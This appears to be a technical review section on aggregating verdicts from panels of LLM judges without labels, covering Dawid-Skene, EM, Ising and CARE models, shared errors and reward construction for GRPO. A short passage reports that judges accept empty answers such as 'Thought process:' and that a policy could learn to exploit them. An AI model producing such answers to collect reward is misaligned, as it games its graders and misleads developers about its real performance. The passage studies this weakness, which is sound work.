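Researchers have used stronger and weaker versions of that assumption. In *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data*, Mazzetto, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues (2023) require every source of labels to beat chance by some margin at all times. Bonald and Combes require only that the judges' reliabilities, measured from −1 for always wrong to 1 for always right, have a positive average. This allows a few judges to be usually wrong, but it gives little protection against poor estimates when the average is barely positive. In one of their simulations, two judges were right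 95% of the time, two were right 5% of the time, and 46 were barely better than guessing. An EM method with a carefully computed starting point mislabelled 40% of the 10,000 tasks, while a weighted vote using the true reliabilities mislabelled 18%.

The assumption is reasonable for LLM judges over a broad mix of prompts, but less so on a narrow topic. If a developer fitted the model only to questions like Yue and Vance's on the capitals of former states, and the panel shared the strict judge's doubts about the correct answers, the developer could get the mirror solution.

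With three or more possible answers, the ambiguity can disappear. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) fits a one-rate version of Dawid-Skene to language models that answer questions themselves. It proves that, with a fixed set of at least three options, the pattern of agreement identifies the models' reliabilities as long as at least three of them perform above or below chance. This holds even if all of them are worse than chance. The proof assumes that models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. With four options, two models that are always wrong would then agree only a third of the time, while two that are always right would always agree. The proof doesn't cover pass/fail verdicts, because they can be wrong in only one way.

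### What the theorems guarantee

*Spectral Methods meet EM* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2014) replaces the majority-vote start with one backed by a proof, to keep EM from stopping at a local maximum. The method splits the judges into three groups and averages each group's verdicts. It measures how those averages vary together, in pairs and all three at once, then solves for each group's average confusion matrix with a tensor decomposition, which is similar to finding a matrix's eigenvectors but works on a three-dimensional array. It uses the group matrices to estimate a rough confusion matrix for each judge, which EM then refines.

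Given enough judges and responses, one round of EM from this start labels every response correctly with high probability. The squared error in a judge's rates for one class, such as its pass rate on wrong responses, shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of responses in that class, and Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can do fundamentally better. The proof requires both classes to occur and each group to give the correct label more often, on average, than any particular wrong one. Gao and Zhou had already proved convergence rates for a modified form of EM in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013).

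The condition on the number of responses contains the thirteenth power of a quantity that is at most one, so it gives no practical sample size. The condition on the number of judges is more informative, because Zhang and colleagues prove that below a certain panel size, every method mislabels at least a fixed share of the responses, however many there are. For judges that are right 60% of the time, their formula puts that size at about three. Even a developer who knew the exact rates of three such judges could do no better than their majority vote on balanced labels, which is right 64.8% of the time.

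The special starting point made little difference. On five crowdsourcing datasets with between 39 and 762 workers, Zhang and colleagues found that it gave error rates within about one percentage point of those from a majority-vote start, and both versions beat majority voting on all five. Bonald and Combes tested several methods on six datasets, including four of those five, and found a clear improvement over majority voting on only two. On a set of 800 questions about whether one sentence implies another, Zhang's method, stopped after ten rounds of EM, had an error of 16%, compared with 10% for majority voting. Zhang and colleagues had reported 7% on the same set after running EM to convergence. Bonald and Combes had also removed workers with fewer than ten labels, so the stopping rule was not the only difference between the tests, but such details evidently can determine whether the model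 beats majority voting.

Running EM from many starting points and keeping the likeliest result can also fail. When each model gave a single answer, Rozza and colleagues found a degenerate solution with a higher likelihood than the one they used. This did not happen when they used each model's distribution over eight sampled answers. With those distributions, weights learned without labels did about as well as weights fitted on labelled questions, and the nine small models together reached 76.9% on 1,560 questions, two points above the best single model.

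### How many responses are enough?

If three judges are each right 60% of the time and half of the responses are correct, any two judges agree on 52% of responses, so the agreement signal $m$ is 2 × 0.52 − 1 = 0.04. On 400 responses, its standard error is about $1/\sqrt{400} = 0.05$, which is larger than the signal. In about one sample in five, a given pair would agree less than half the time, as if one of the two judges were worse than chance. With three pairs, about half of all samples would contain at least one such pair, and the formula for the accuracies would fail or return meaningless values.

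Better judges need far fewer responses. The table gives large-sample approximations for three equally accurate judges, balanced labels and a single accuracy per judge:

| Accuracy of each judge | Pairwise agreement | Signal $m$ | Responses for a standard error of 5 points in accuracy | For 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 0.04 | 1,800 | 11,400 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.16 | 410 | 2,600 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.36 | 150 | 930 |
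| 90% | 82% | 0.64 | 50 | 320 |

Uneven panels can need more responses. Bonald and Combes prove that, in the worst case, any method needs a number of responses proportional to $1/(a^4\varepsilon^2)$ to estimate every reliability to within $\varepsilon$, where $a$ is the strength, on the 0-to-1 scale, of the most informative judges available for comparison. Halving $a$ therefore multiplies the requirement by 16. The hard case is one excellent judge and two weak ones, because the formula for the excellent judge divides by the agreement between the weak two, which is small and therefore noisy. Their method, triangular estimation, applies the formula to the pair with the strongest measured agreement and comes within a constant and a logarithmic factor of this lower bound.

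### Rating scales and small sets

Judges that grade on a scale have many more error rates to estimate. On a five-point scale each judge's confusion matrix has 25 cells, so a panel of five has 125. AGORA, the aggregator that Ahn proposed for small evaluation sets, needs 25 parameters for the same panel. It borrows from item response theory, which psychologists developed to score tests and examinees together. Each response $i$ has a hidden quality $\theta_i$, and judge $j$ gives it a rating of at least $k$ with probability

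$$P(Y_{ij} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha_j\theta_i-\beta_{jk})}}$$

The thresholds $\beta_{jk}$ describe how lenient or severe judge $j$ is, and the discrimination $\alpha_j$ describes how steeply its ratings rise with quality. The judge's weight in the combined score grows roughly with $\alpha_j^2$. A prior pulls the discrimination of uninformative judges towards zero. AGORA requires every $\alpha_j$ to be positive. This excludes the mirror solution, but it also means that AGORA can only ignore a reliably wrong judge, whereas Dawid-Skene could reverse its verdicts.

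Besides the dialogue responses (Topical-Chat) and translated segments (WMT22) described earlier, Ahn compared the two models on 1,600 news summaries (SummEval), and then refitted both on random subsets of 50 items from each benchmark. The table shows how much each model's rank correlation with human ratings exceeded that of the plain mean of the five judges:

| | Dawid-Skene, full set | Dawid-Skene, 50 items | AGORA, full set | AGORA, 50 items |
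|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.034 | +0.003 | +0.035 | +0.024 |
| Topical-Chat | +0.023 | +0.010 | +0.033 | +0.028 |
| WMT22 | +0.007 | −0.003 | +0.010 | +0.007 |

With 50 summaries, 86% of the confusion-matrix cells had fewer than five observations, compared with 25% on the full set. Ahn also drew 30 random five-judge panels from 14 candidates. At 50 items, Dawid-Skene did worse on average than the plain mean on all three benchmarks, and at 200 items the two did about equally well. Equal weights may well be the better choice on sets this small.

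These results carry over only partly to pass/fail rewards. With two categories, a Dawid-Skene judge and an AGORA judge each have two free parameters, so the main saving in parameters disappears. Ahn's Dawid-Skene baseline also treated the ratings as unordered categories and ran for ten rounds of EM, which may be too few because EM can converge slowly.

Ahn proposes a way to predict, without human labels, whether weighting is worthwhile. The method averages each judge's rank correlations with the other judges, then divides the standard deviation of these averages by their mean. AGORA's gain over the plain mean tended to be larger when this ratio was higher, meaning the judges agreed less evenly. The rank correlation between the ratio and the gain was 0.73 across 60 panels on SummEval and 0.61 on Topical-Chat.

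### Difficulty as a missing variable

Suppose that, contrary to the assumption of constant behaviour, half of the wrong responses are obviously wrong and each judge passes 5% of them, while the other half are subtly wrong and each judge passes 45%. Every judge then has a false positive rate of 25%. Under conditional independence, three judges would all pass 1.6% of wrong responses. They actually all pass 4.6%, nearly three times as many, because their mistakes concentrate on the subtle half, even though no judge has influenced another or copied its training data. Because the model leaves out difficulty, it overestimates the reliability of unanimous verdicts.

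Including difficulty makes the model harder to estimate, because each response adds an unknown and a panel of three judges gives only three verdicts to estimate it from. GLAD, the extension with an ability for each judge and an ease for each item, did slightly worse than Dawid-Skene on all three of Ahn's full sets and slightly better on all three with 50 items. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of modeling difficulty, because GLAD also replaces each judge's confusion matrix with a single number.

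Pairwise comparisons handle difficulty more naturally, because two responses of similar quality are hard to tell apart. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, built a model called BT-sigma on this idea. It extends the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each item a score and predicts the winner of a comparison from the difference. In BT-sigma, judge $k$ prefers response $i$ to response $j$ with probability

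$$P_k(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(q_i-q_j)/\sigma_k}}$$

Here $q_i$ and $q_j$ are the scores of the two responses, and $\sigma_k$ sets how large a score difference judge $k$ needs to be confident. A judge with a small $\sigma_k$ is confident even when the scores are close. The model estimates the scores and the $\sigma_k$ values together, without labels. Since stretching all the scores would have the same effect as shrinking every $\sigma_k$, a judge's $\sigma_k$ is meaningful only relative to the other judges' values.

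With eight open-weight judges of up to nine billion parameters, BT-sigma raised the average rank correlation with human ratings from 0.494 to 0.505 on SummEval and from 0.585 to 0.598 on Topical-Chat, compared with a Bradley-Terry model that weights all judges equally. The estimated sharpness $1/\sigma_k$ correlated at 0.72 and 0.67 with the judges' agreement with humans, and at 0.90 and 0.93 with how rarely a judge contradicted itself by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. So $\sigma_k$ seems to measure consistency more than correctness. A judge that always prefers the longer response never contradicts itself in this way, and Qian and colleagues warn that better agreement doesn't remove biases the judges share.

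The comparisons also require many calls to each judge. Qian and colleagues had each judge compare every pair of responses in both orders. For a group of 16 responses to one prompt, that is 240 comparisons per judge, while pass/fail grading takes 16 calls.

### Few responses from any one policy

Training produces many responses, but each update changes the policy that writes them. Suppose one update uses 64 prompts with 16 responses each, or 1,024 in all. If three judges are each right 80% of the time, the estimate of each judge's accuracy from one batch has a standard error of about 1.9 points. If they are each right 60% of the time, the standard error is 6.7 points. Both figures assume independent responses, but responses to the same prompt are similar, and a judge tends to make the same errors on them. If a judge's errors on the 16 responses to a prompt have a correlation of 0.2, the batch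 provides about as much information as 256 independent responses, and the standard errors double.

Including older batches reduces this sampling error, but those batches come from an older policy. Mazzetto and colleagues prove an error bound for drifting sources that has a sampling term, which shrinks with the square root of the number of past items, and a drift term, which adds up every change in accuracy over those items. Suppose again that responses are independent, and that the accuracy of the 80% judges falls by 0.2 points at each update. An average over the last 20 batches has a sampling error of 0.4 points but overstates the current accuracy by 1.9 points because of the drift, which makes it about as inaccurate as an estimate from the latest batch alone. An average over the last six batches would be more accurate, with a sampling error of 0.8 points and a drift error of 0.5 points.

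A developer doesn't know the rate of drift in advance, so the algorithm by Mazzetto and colleagues compares agreement rates over windows of different lengths and uses the differences to decide how far back to look. This takes little bookkeeping, because the agreement formula needs only a running count for each pair of judges. But the proof assumes that the drift doesn't depend on the estimates. Mazzetto and colleagues distinguish their setting from reinforcement learning, where the policy's decisions affect which samples come next.

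Reliability estimates depend on the mix of responses as well as their number. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a common label-free reliability figure divides the variance in quality across the scored samples by that variance plus estimation error. If a policy's responses become more alike in quality, the figure falls even though the judge hasn't changed.

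Pass/fail estimates have a related problem, because the estimate of how often the judges reward a wrong response gets less precise as the policy improves and produces fewer wrong responses. When 95% of responses are correct, a batch of 1,024 contains about 51 wrong ones. Even if we knew which 51 were wrong, an estimate of a specificity of 0.8 would have a standard error of 5.6 percentage points, and without labels the error is larger.

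## What happens when the judges make the same mistakes?

Suppose a panel has three judges. Judge A is right 70% of the time, and judge B is an exact copy of A, perhaps because the developer called the same model through two providers. Judge C is right 90% of the time and errs independently of the other two. Half of the responses are correct, and each judge is as accurate on correct responses as on wrong ones.

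A and B always agree, so $m_{AB} = 1$ in the agreement formula. Each of them agrees with C on 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of responses, so $m_{AC} = m_{BC} = 0.32$. The formula then gives

$$a_A = a_B = \sqrt{\frac{1 \times 0.32}{0.32}} = 1 \qquad a_C = \sqrt{\frac{0.32 \times 0.32}{1}} = 0.32$$

These values correspond to estimated accuracies of 100% for the copies and 66% for C. The weighted vote therefore follows the copies on every response and is right 70% of the time, although C alone is right 90% of the time.

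As in the previous section's example of shared mistakes, the incorrect rates fit the verdicts perfectly, so more responses would only make them look more certain. EM reaches the same rates if it starts from the majority vote. The copies always form the majority, so EM begins by labeling every response as they do, and further rounds leave the labels and rates unchanged.

The figure of 66% correctly measures how often C agrees with the copies. Fitting the Dawid-Skene model finds the hidden label that best explains the agreement among the judges, which here is the copies' verdict. The model does not ensure that this label corresponds to correctness. If most of the judges prefer long answers, the label may be closer to "long" than to "correct", and the judges with the strongest preference for length will get the most weight. No score computed from the verdicts alone can reveal this error, and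 training can make it more common.

The judges don't have to be copies for this to happen. To measure how far two judges share mistakes, mark each judge's verdict on each response as 1 if it is an error and 0 if not, and correlate the two columns. The table keeps the true accuracies at 70%, 70% and 90% and varies only the correlation between A's errors and B's:

| Correlation of A's and B's errors | A and B agree on | Estimated accuracy of A and B | Estimated accuracy of C |
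|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 70% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 66% | 79% | 78% |
| 0.4 | 75% | 85% | 73% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 66% |

A correlation of about 0.2 is enough to rank the best judge last.

Shared errors also distort the weighted vote when the estimated rates are right, because the vote counts the same evidence more than once. At the copies' true accuracy, a pass from one copy multiplies the odds that a response is correct by 2.33, and a fail from C divides them by 9. Passes from two copies multiply the odds by 5.4, so C's fail still decides the verdict. A third copy would raise the multiplier to 12.7 and outvote C without adding any information.

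### How many votes is a panel worth?

Survey statisticians face a similar problem when they interview several people from the same household, whose answers tend to be alike. They use a formula by Leslie Kish to calculate how many independent interviews would be equally informative. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to LLM judges. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of $\bar\phi$, the effective number of votes is

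$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

If the errors are uncorrelated, nine judges count as nine votes. If the judges are copies, they count as one.

Kohli's panel had nine judges from seven model families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. They labelled 1,000 items from each of three language-inference datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the better of two explanations for a short story. Each item has labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct. A fourth test used 1,000 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a benchmark in which one response in each pair is known to be better.

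On MNLI the average correlation was 0.391, which makes the nine judges worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. All nine were right on 290 of the 1,000 items and wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. To measure the effect of these shared errors, Kohli simulated a panel with the same confusion matrices but independent votes.

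| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid-Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Votes weighted by measured accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Simulated independent panel | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

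The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by 0.2 points. Dawid-Skene and accuracy weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote and the simulated panel, and on MNLI Dawid-Skene did worse than the majority vote. Accuracy weighting and identifying the best judge both require correct labels, so a developer without labels could not have done either.

Adding more judges would hardly help, because the effective number of votes approaches $1/\bar\phi$ as $k$ grows, which is about 2.6 on MNLI. Five of the judges already provide 1.96 effective votes on average. Changes to the prompt wording, label order and sampling temperature left the effective number of votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94, and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%.

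Shared errors also make unanimity less reliable than it appears. When all nine judges gave the same label on MNLI, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would be wrong about 0.02% of the time. A model that assumes independence gives the unanimous label a posterior probability close to 1.

Some of the shared errors may reflect ambiguous items rather than mistakes by the judges. Of the 51 items that every judge got "wrong", 36 came from the third of the dataset on which people disagreed most, and on 22 of them fewer than half the annotators chose the label counted as correct. But ambiguity explains only part of the result. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes, and the RewardBench figure doesn't depend on a poll of annotators.

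Item difficulty also explains surprisingly little of the gap, although the previous section showed that it can produce excess agreement. The simulation already allowed each judge's error rates to vary with the amount of human disagreement. This accounted for 6.8% of the gap on MNLI with three levels of disagreement and 13.5% with ten. The true share could be larger, because human disagreement is only a rough measure of how hard an item is for language models.

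Kohli tested models released in 2024 and 2025 on classification and preference tasks with fixed items. Judges that grade long answers against a rubric may share more errors or fewer. Kohli also didn't train a policy, so the figures describe a panel before any policy has been trained against it.

### Do different model families help?

Choosing judges from different developers did little to reduce shared errors in Kohli's panel. The two same-family pairs had error correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different families: Claude with Gemini (0.60), GPT-4o with Claude (0.59) and Mistral with DeepSeek (0.56). When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, the remaining seven were together worth 1.93 votes, less than the full panel of nine was worth, because the best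 judges tended to fail on the same items.

Balasubramanian and colleagues found a clearer family effect with a panel of ten judges: three Claude models, three Llama models and two each from OpenAI and DeepSeek. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were the most strongly linked pair on all three tasks. Pairs from the same family were linked 1.3 times as strongly as other pairs when judging whether a passage answers a question, 1.7 times when judging toxicity and 2.1 times when judging summaries. Their panel had more same-family pairs than Kohli's, which makes the effect easier to detect, and they measured the link between two judges that remains after accounting for the others, while Kohli used plain correlations. Choosing judges from several families is probably still sensible, but a developer can't assume it makes the judges independent.

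### Modelling the links between judges

If the links between judges can be estimated, the vote can allow for them. Balasubramanian and colleagues do this with an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets whose atoms influence their neighbours. For a hidden label $y$ and verdicts $v_j$, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the probability of a row of verdicts is proportional to

$$\exp\left(\sum_j h_j^{(y)} v_j + \sum_{j<k} W_{jk}^{(y)} v_j v_k\right)$$

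The first term describes how readily each judge passes a response with label $y$. The coupling $W_{jk}$ describes how strongly judges $j$ and $k$ are linked, and a positive value makes them more likely to both pass a response. If all the couplings are zero, this is the Dawid-Skene model.

The simpler version uses the same couplings for correct and wrong responses. The coupling terms then cancel in the odds, and the posterior is again a weighted vote, but with weights that account for the couplings. In the opening example, the standard formula gives each copy a weight of 1.69, or 3.39 for the pair. The corrected weights for the pair add up to 1.69, so the copies count as one judge, and C, with a weight of 4.39, decides the verdict.

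That correction requires knowing that A and B are copies, which three judges' verdicts can't establish. With three judges, the simpler version has ten unknowns, but the verdict patterns supply only seven free frequencies. With four judges, there are 15 of each. The fuller version, with separate couplings for correct and wrong responses, needs at least five judges, which give 31 unknowns and 31 free frequencies. Having at least as many frequencies as unknowns is necessary, but it doesn't guarantee that the data determine the couplings.

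When couplings differ between correct and wrong responses, the pattern of agreement among judges is itself evidence of whether a response is correct. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that ignoring this evidence can cause errors that persist however large the panel is. In their construction, every judge is better than chance. A modest majority of judges fails each wrong response. On correct responses the judges vote as a bloc, so a very large majority usually passes the response but occasionally fails it. If the bloc fails one correct response in five and half of all responses are correct, a vote that assumes independence is wrong 10% of the time even with infinitely many judges. A rule that uses the true couplings treats a very large majority of fails as evidence that the response is correct, and its error falls to zero as the panel grows. Few real panels are likely to fail correct responses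 more unanimously than wrong ones, so the theorem shows how large the error can get rather than its usual size.

Their three-judge example is similarly extreme. For one pattern of verdicts, the true chance that the response is correct is 3.8%, but a calculation that assumes independence gives 96.8%, even with each judge's correct individual rates. That pattern occurs on about one response in 400. The example also uses couplings of up to 4.8 in size, while the strongest coupling they estimated between real judges was 0.69.

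On real data the gains were large. Balasubramanian and colleagues fitted the models to unlabelled verdicts from all ten judges and measured accuracy on other items:

| | Passage relevance | Toxicity | Summary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80.4% | 69.5% | 56.1% |
| Weighted vote assuming independence | 82.0% | 69.4% | 73.7% |
| Ising, same couplings | 89.9% | 78.0% | 80.6% |
| Ising, separate couplings | 91.2% | 79.2% | 80.1% |

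The better Ising model beat the independent weighted vote by seven to ten points on each task. The fits used 1,000 to 3,000 unlabelled items, depending on the task. On the summaries, which had the fewest items, the Ising model with more unknowns did slightly worse than the one with fewer.

These results are hard to reconcile with Kohli's conclusion that the judges, not the aggregation method, are the bottleneck. The effective number of votes describes how much noise a plain average removes, but it doesn't limit what a rule can learn from the full pattern of verdicts. Kohli tried weights based on the correlations between judges' errors, fitted with correct labels. They closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%. The tasks and panels differ too much to show which result is more typical. Fitting an Ising model to Kohli's verdicts would be a direct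 test.

The theory also covers less than the experiments do, because the proofs assume the rule uses the true couplings. In practice, the developer has to estimate these couplings with an approximate form of EM, and Balasubramanian and colleagues leave open whether that procedure finds the right values.

### Separating quality from length

An Ising model shows which judges agree, but not why. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) adds the causes to the model. It assumes each judge's score depends on the response's quality and on one or more confounders, which are hidden properties such as length or style that affect several judges at once. The aim is to estimate both and score responses on quality alone.

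CARE has two versions. The one for numerical scores, CARE-SVD, starts from the inverse of the scores' covariance matrix. An entry in this inverse, $\Theta$, is zero when two judges' scores are unrelated once the other judges' scores are known. CARE splits the matrix into two parts, $\Theta \approx S - L$, by minimising

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \Theta - (S - L)\rVert_F^2 + \gamma\left(\lVert S\rVert_1 + \tau\lVert L\rVert_*\right)$$

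The first term keeps the two parts close to the data. The penalty on $S$ favours few direct links between judges, and the penalty on $L$ favours few hidden factors. CARE then extracts the factors from $L$ and treats the strongest one as quality.

That last step assumes that quality affects the judges' scores more than anything else does. If length has the larger effect, CARE will treat length as quality and remove the real quality signal as a confounder. Zhao and colleagues suggest either comparing the factors with a small set of human ratings or choosing the factor that affects the judges most evenly. The second method would not help if all the judges shared the same preference for length equally.

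The proof that CARE can find the factors has a similar weakness. It requires the patterns of influence to be orthogonal, so if quality raises every judge's score, a confounder has to raise some scores and lower others. A bias that pushes every judge in the same direction violates this condition. Suppose five judges are each right 70% of the time, each judge's verdict also matches whether the response is long 75% of the time, and length is unrelated to correctness. On the 0-to-1 scale these two influences are 0.4 and 0.5, and any two judges have an agreement signal of 0.4² + 0.5² = 0.41. A single hidden label would produce the same agreement if every judge were 82% accurate, so we can't tell from pairwise agreement that there are two causes. Zhao and colleagues prove that small departures from orthogonality cause only small errors, but the departure in this example is large.

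CARE-Tensor, the version for pass/fail verdicts and preferences, uses three-way agreement, like the spectral method in the previous section. It sorts the judges into three groups with no strong direct links between them, then estimates the average verdicts for four kinds of response: good or bad, with or without the confounder. It must still identify which two of the four kinds are good, and it again uses the strongest factor to do so.

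Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on 12 sets of data with panels of 11 to 20 small models, of up to 14 billion parameters. On the six sets with numerical ratings, CARE-SVD had the lowest error every time. The largest reduction, 26.8%, was relative to a majority vote on a dataset called UltraFeedback. The plain mean was a stronger baseline there, and CARE's error was about 9% lower than the mean's. On the other six sets the results were more mixed:

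| Accuracy | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (preferences) | 51.7% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | 69.1% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU, better response | 70.1% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU, safer response | 69.8% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP (preferences) | 62.6% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summaries (preferences) | 60.0% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

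CARE-Tensor beat both the majority vote and Dawid-Skene on all six datasets. CARE-SVD did worse than the majority vote on three of them, and on SHP it was the least accurate method tested. Dawid-Skene scored 15 points below the majority vote on both PKU datasets. Shared errors can cause a drop like this, but these results don't show whether they did.

The confounders that CARE found can be partly identified. On a set of peer reviews, one confounder had a rank correlation of 0.49 with review length. On the PKU safety data, the confounder's correlation with length was only 0.12, so it mostly represented something else.

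One test especially relevant to rewards used six empty answers, each consisting only of a phrase such as "Thought process:" or a punctuation mark. Earlier researchers had found that judges often accept such answers. The majority vote accepted each of the six 44% to 67% of the time. CARE-Tensor never accepted two of them, but accepted each of the other four 37% to 50% of the time. A policy that learned to give one of those four answers would still be rewarded more than a third of the time.

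### Is it better to drop the weaker judges?

A developer whose nine judges are worth only two votes may still have reason to keep them all, even though keeping only the best few would save money. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, argues for keeping them when the goal is an accurate probability and not just a verdict. An ideal forecaster never does worse with an extra judge, because it can ignore a useless one and reverse the verdicts of one that is usually wrong.

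Li compared full panels of 38 to 174 judges with the most accurate three, five or ten on four benchmarks of response pairs. Li measured log-loss, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the right answer. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.69. Before any correction, the small panels often did better. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs, the best three judges were right 80.3% of the time with a log-loss of 0.50, while all 38 were right 73.9% of the time with a log-loss of 1.22. Dawid-Skene on the full panel scored 1.68, much worse than always answering 50%, because its posteriors were extreme even when they were wrong.

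Li then calibrated the probabilities, using items with known answers to fit a curve from the panel's raw probability to the observed frequency of right answers. This reversed the ranking. On RewardBench 2, the full panel of 174 had a log-loss of 0.006, compared with 0.013 for the best five. The full panel had the lower loss in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and the difference in the twelfth was not statistically significant. On JudgeBench, it also beat a panel with one judge per model family by 0.016 to 0.019, so the gain didn't come only from adding near-copies.

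However, the calibrated losses are suspiciously low. Every pair on which the panel favours the wrong answer adds at least 0.69 to the total loss, so an average of 0.016 on JudgeBench means the calibrated panel favoured the wrong answer on at most 2.3% of pairs, down from 26% before calibration. Rescaling a single score can't normally correct so many errors. It could if the better response nearly always had the same label in the data, because the calibration curve could then learn the labelling instead of the judges' reliability. Unless something else explains the drop, the uncalibrated results are safer to rely on.

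The theoretical argument for keeping weak judges doesn't depend on these figures, but it applies only if the forecaster knows how reliable each judge is and how the judges' errors are related. Li used half of each benchmark's correct answers for calibration in the main experiments, and at least 20 in the smallest test. A developer who has only the verdicts is working with an uncalibrated panel, the kind in which weak judges did harm.

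### Errors shared by responses to the same prompt

Errors can also be shared across responses. If a judge misunderstands a question about warfarin, it may misgrade all 16 answers to it. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, looked for this in maths problems graded by rule-based programs that compare the final answer with a known one. Such a program can reject a correct answer because it can't parse a fraction or a square root. Final answers to the same prompt tend to have the same form, so the same error can recur across them.

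Xin sampled eight responses to each of 24,998 problems from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. Errors in responses to the same problem had a correlation of 0.53, so by Kish's formula eight responses are equivalent to 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.70 independent ones. The correlation was close to zero for answers with units attached, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. In a partial run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the overall correlation was 0.66.

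These figures mix several causes. If a program made no errors on half of the problems and erred independently on each response to the other half with 50% probability, the pooled correlation would be 0.33, even though no response's error affected another's. Xin acknowledges that the estimate includes differences in difficulty between prompts. Xin also computed the estimate from the programs' verdicts and the answer keys, without the human labels, which covered only 5,556 of about 200,000 responses. It is therefore unclear how much of the correlation comes from grading errors and how much from whether the model could solve the problem.

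For GRPO, the effect depends on how many of a group's responses the error affects. If a grader wrongly fails all eight correct responses to a prompt, the policy learns nothing from that prompt's reward. If it fails only the four that use a fraction, the update pushes the policy away from four correct answers and towards the other format. Xin recalculated the advantages under four sets of grading rules and found that switching rules reversed the sign of at least one advantage in at most 0.83% of groups. But all four were simple rules that mostly agreed, so LLM judges could disagree far more often.

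A second grader can correct errors that the first makes on a whole group of responses if it handles answer formats that the first misjudges. A grader that misjudges the same formats would not help. On answers with units, the strictest program matched the human labels 60% of the time, while a program that compares numerical values matched them every time. Xin argues that adding graders can't solve the problem because the similarity is among the responses in the group, not among the graders, but that seems too strong.

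Correlated errors within groups also leave less information for estimating reliability. At a correlation of 0.53, the previous section's batch of 1,024 responses would provide only as much information as about 114 independent ones, less than half the number at the correlation of 0.2 assumed there. The standard errors would be three times as large as with 1,024 independent responses.

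## How are estimated reliabilities turned into a training reward?

The Dawid-Skene model gives each response a posterior, the estimated probability that it is correct. Al Mujahid and colleagues used the model to label code comments and kept the posterior, the most probable label and a confidence margin for each comment. A training reward has to be a single number, which a developer can compute in three ways. The first is a hard label, which is 1 if the posterior is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The second is the posterior itself. The third is the log-odds, which is the weighted vote before it is converted into a probability.

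### Three rewards from the same verdicts

The table applies all three to a group of six responses. It uses judges A, B and C from the earlier example, with their true rates and a prior of 0.5. The last four columns give the GRPO advantages, with a majority vote for comparison.

| Response | A | B | C | Posterior | Majority vote | Hard label | Posterior as reward | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
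| 1 | pass | pass | pass | 0.95 | +0.71 | +1 | +1.26 | +1.32 |
| 2 | pass | pass | fail | 0.89 | +0.71 | +1 | +1.10 | +0.96 |
| 3 | pass | fail | pass | 0.66 | +0.71 | +1 | +0.44 | +0.32 |
| 4 | fail | pass | pass | 0.33 | +0.71 | −1 | −0.49 | −0.29 |
| 5 | fail | pass | fail | 0.18 | −1.41 | −1 | −0.93 | −0.65 |
| 6 | fail | fail | fail | 0.02 | −1.41 | −1 | −1.38 | −1.65 |

Responses 3 and 4 are the two disputed responses from the earlier example. The majority vote gives them the same advantage, so the update reinforces both equally. With the posterior as the reward, the update makes response 3 more likely and response 4 less likely. The hard label also separates the two, but it rewards response 3 as much as response 1, even though about a third of responses with the same verdicts as response 3 are wrong.

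A drawback of finer rewards is that GRPO can turn small differences between them into large advantages. Suppose that A and B pass all 16 responses to a prompt and C fails one of them. The hard label is 1 for every response, so the policy learns nothing from this prompt. The posterior is 0.95 for 15 responses and 0.89 for the other one. Dividing by the standard deviation gives that response an advantage of −3.9, even though C is right only 60% of the time. Dr.GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, would give it an advantage of only −0.05. A posterior reward therefore fits Dr.GRPO better, since the size of the update then reflects how much the posteriors differ.

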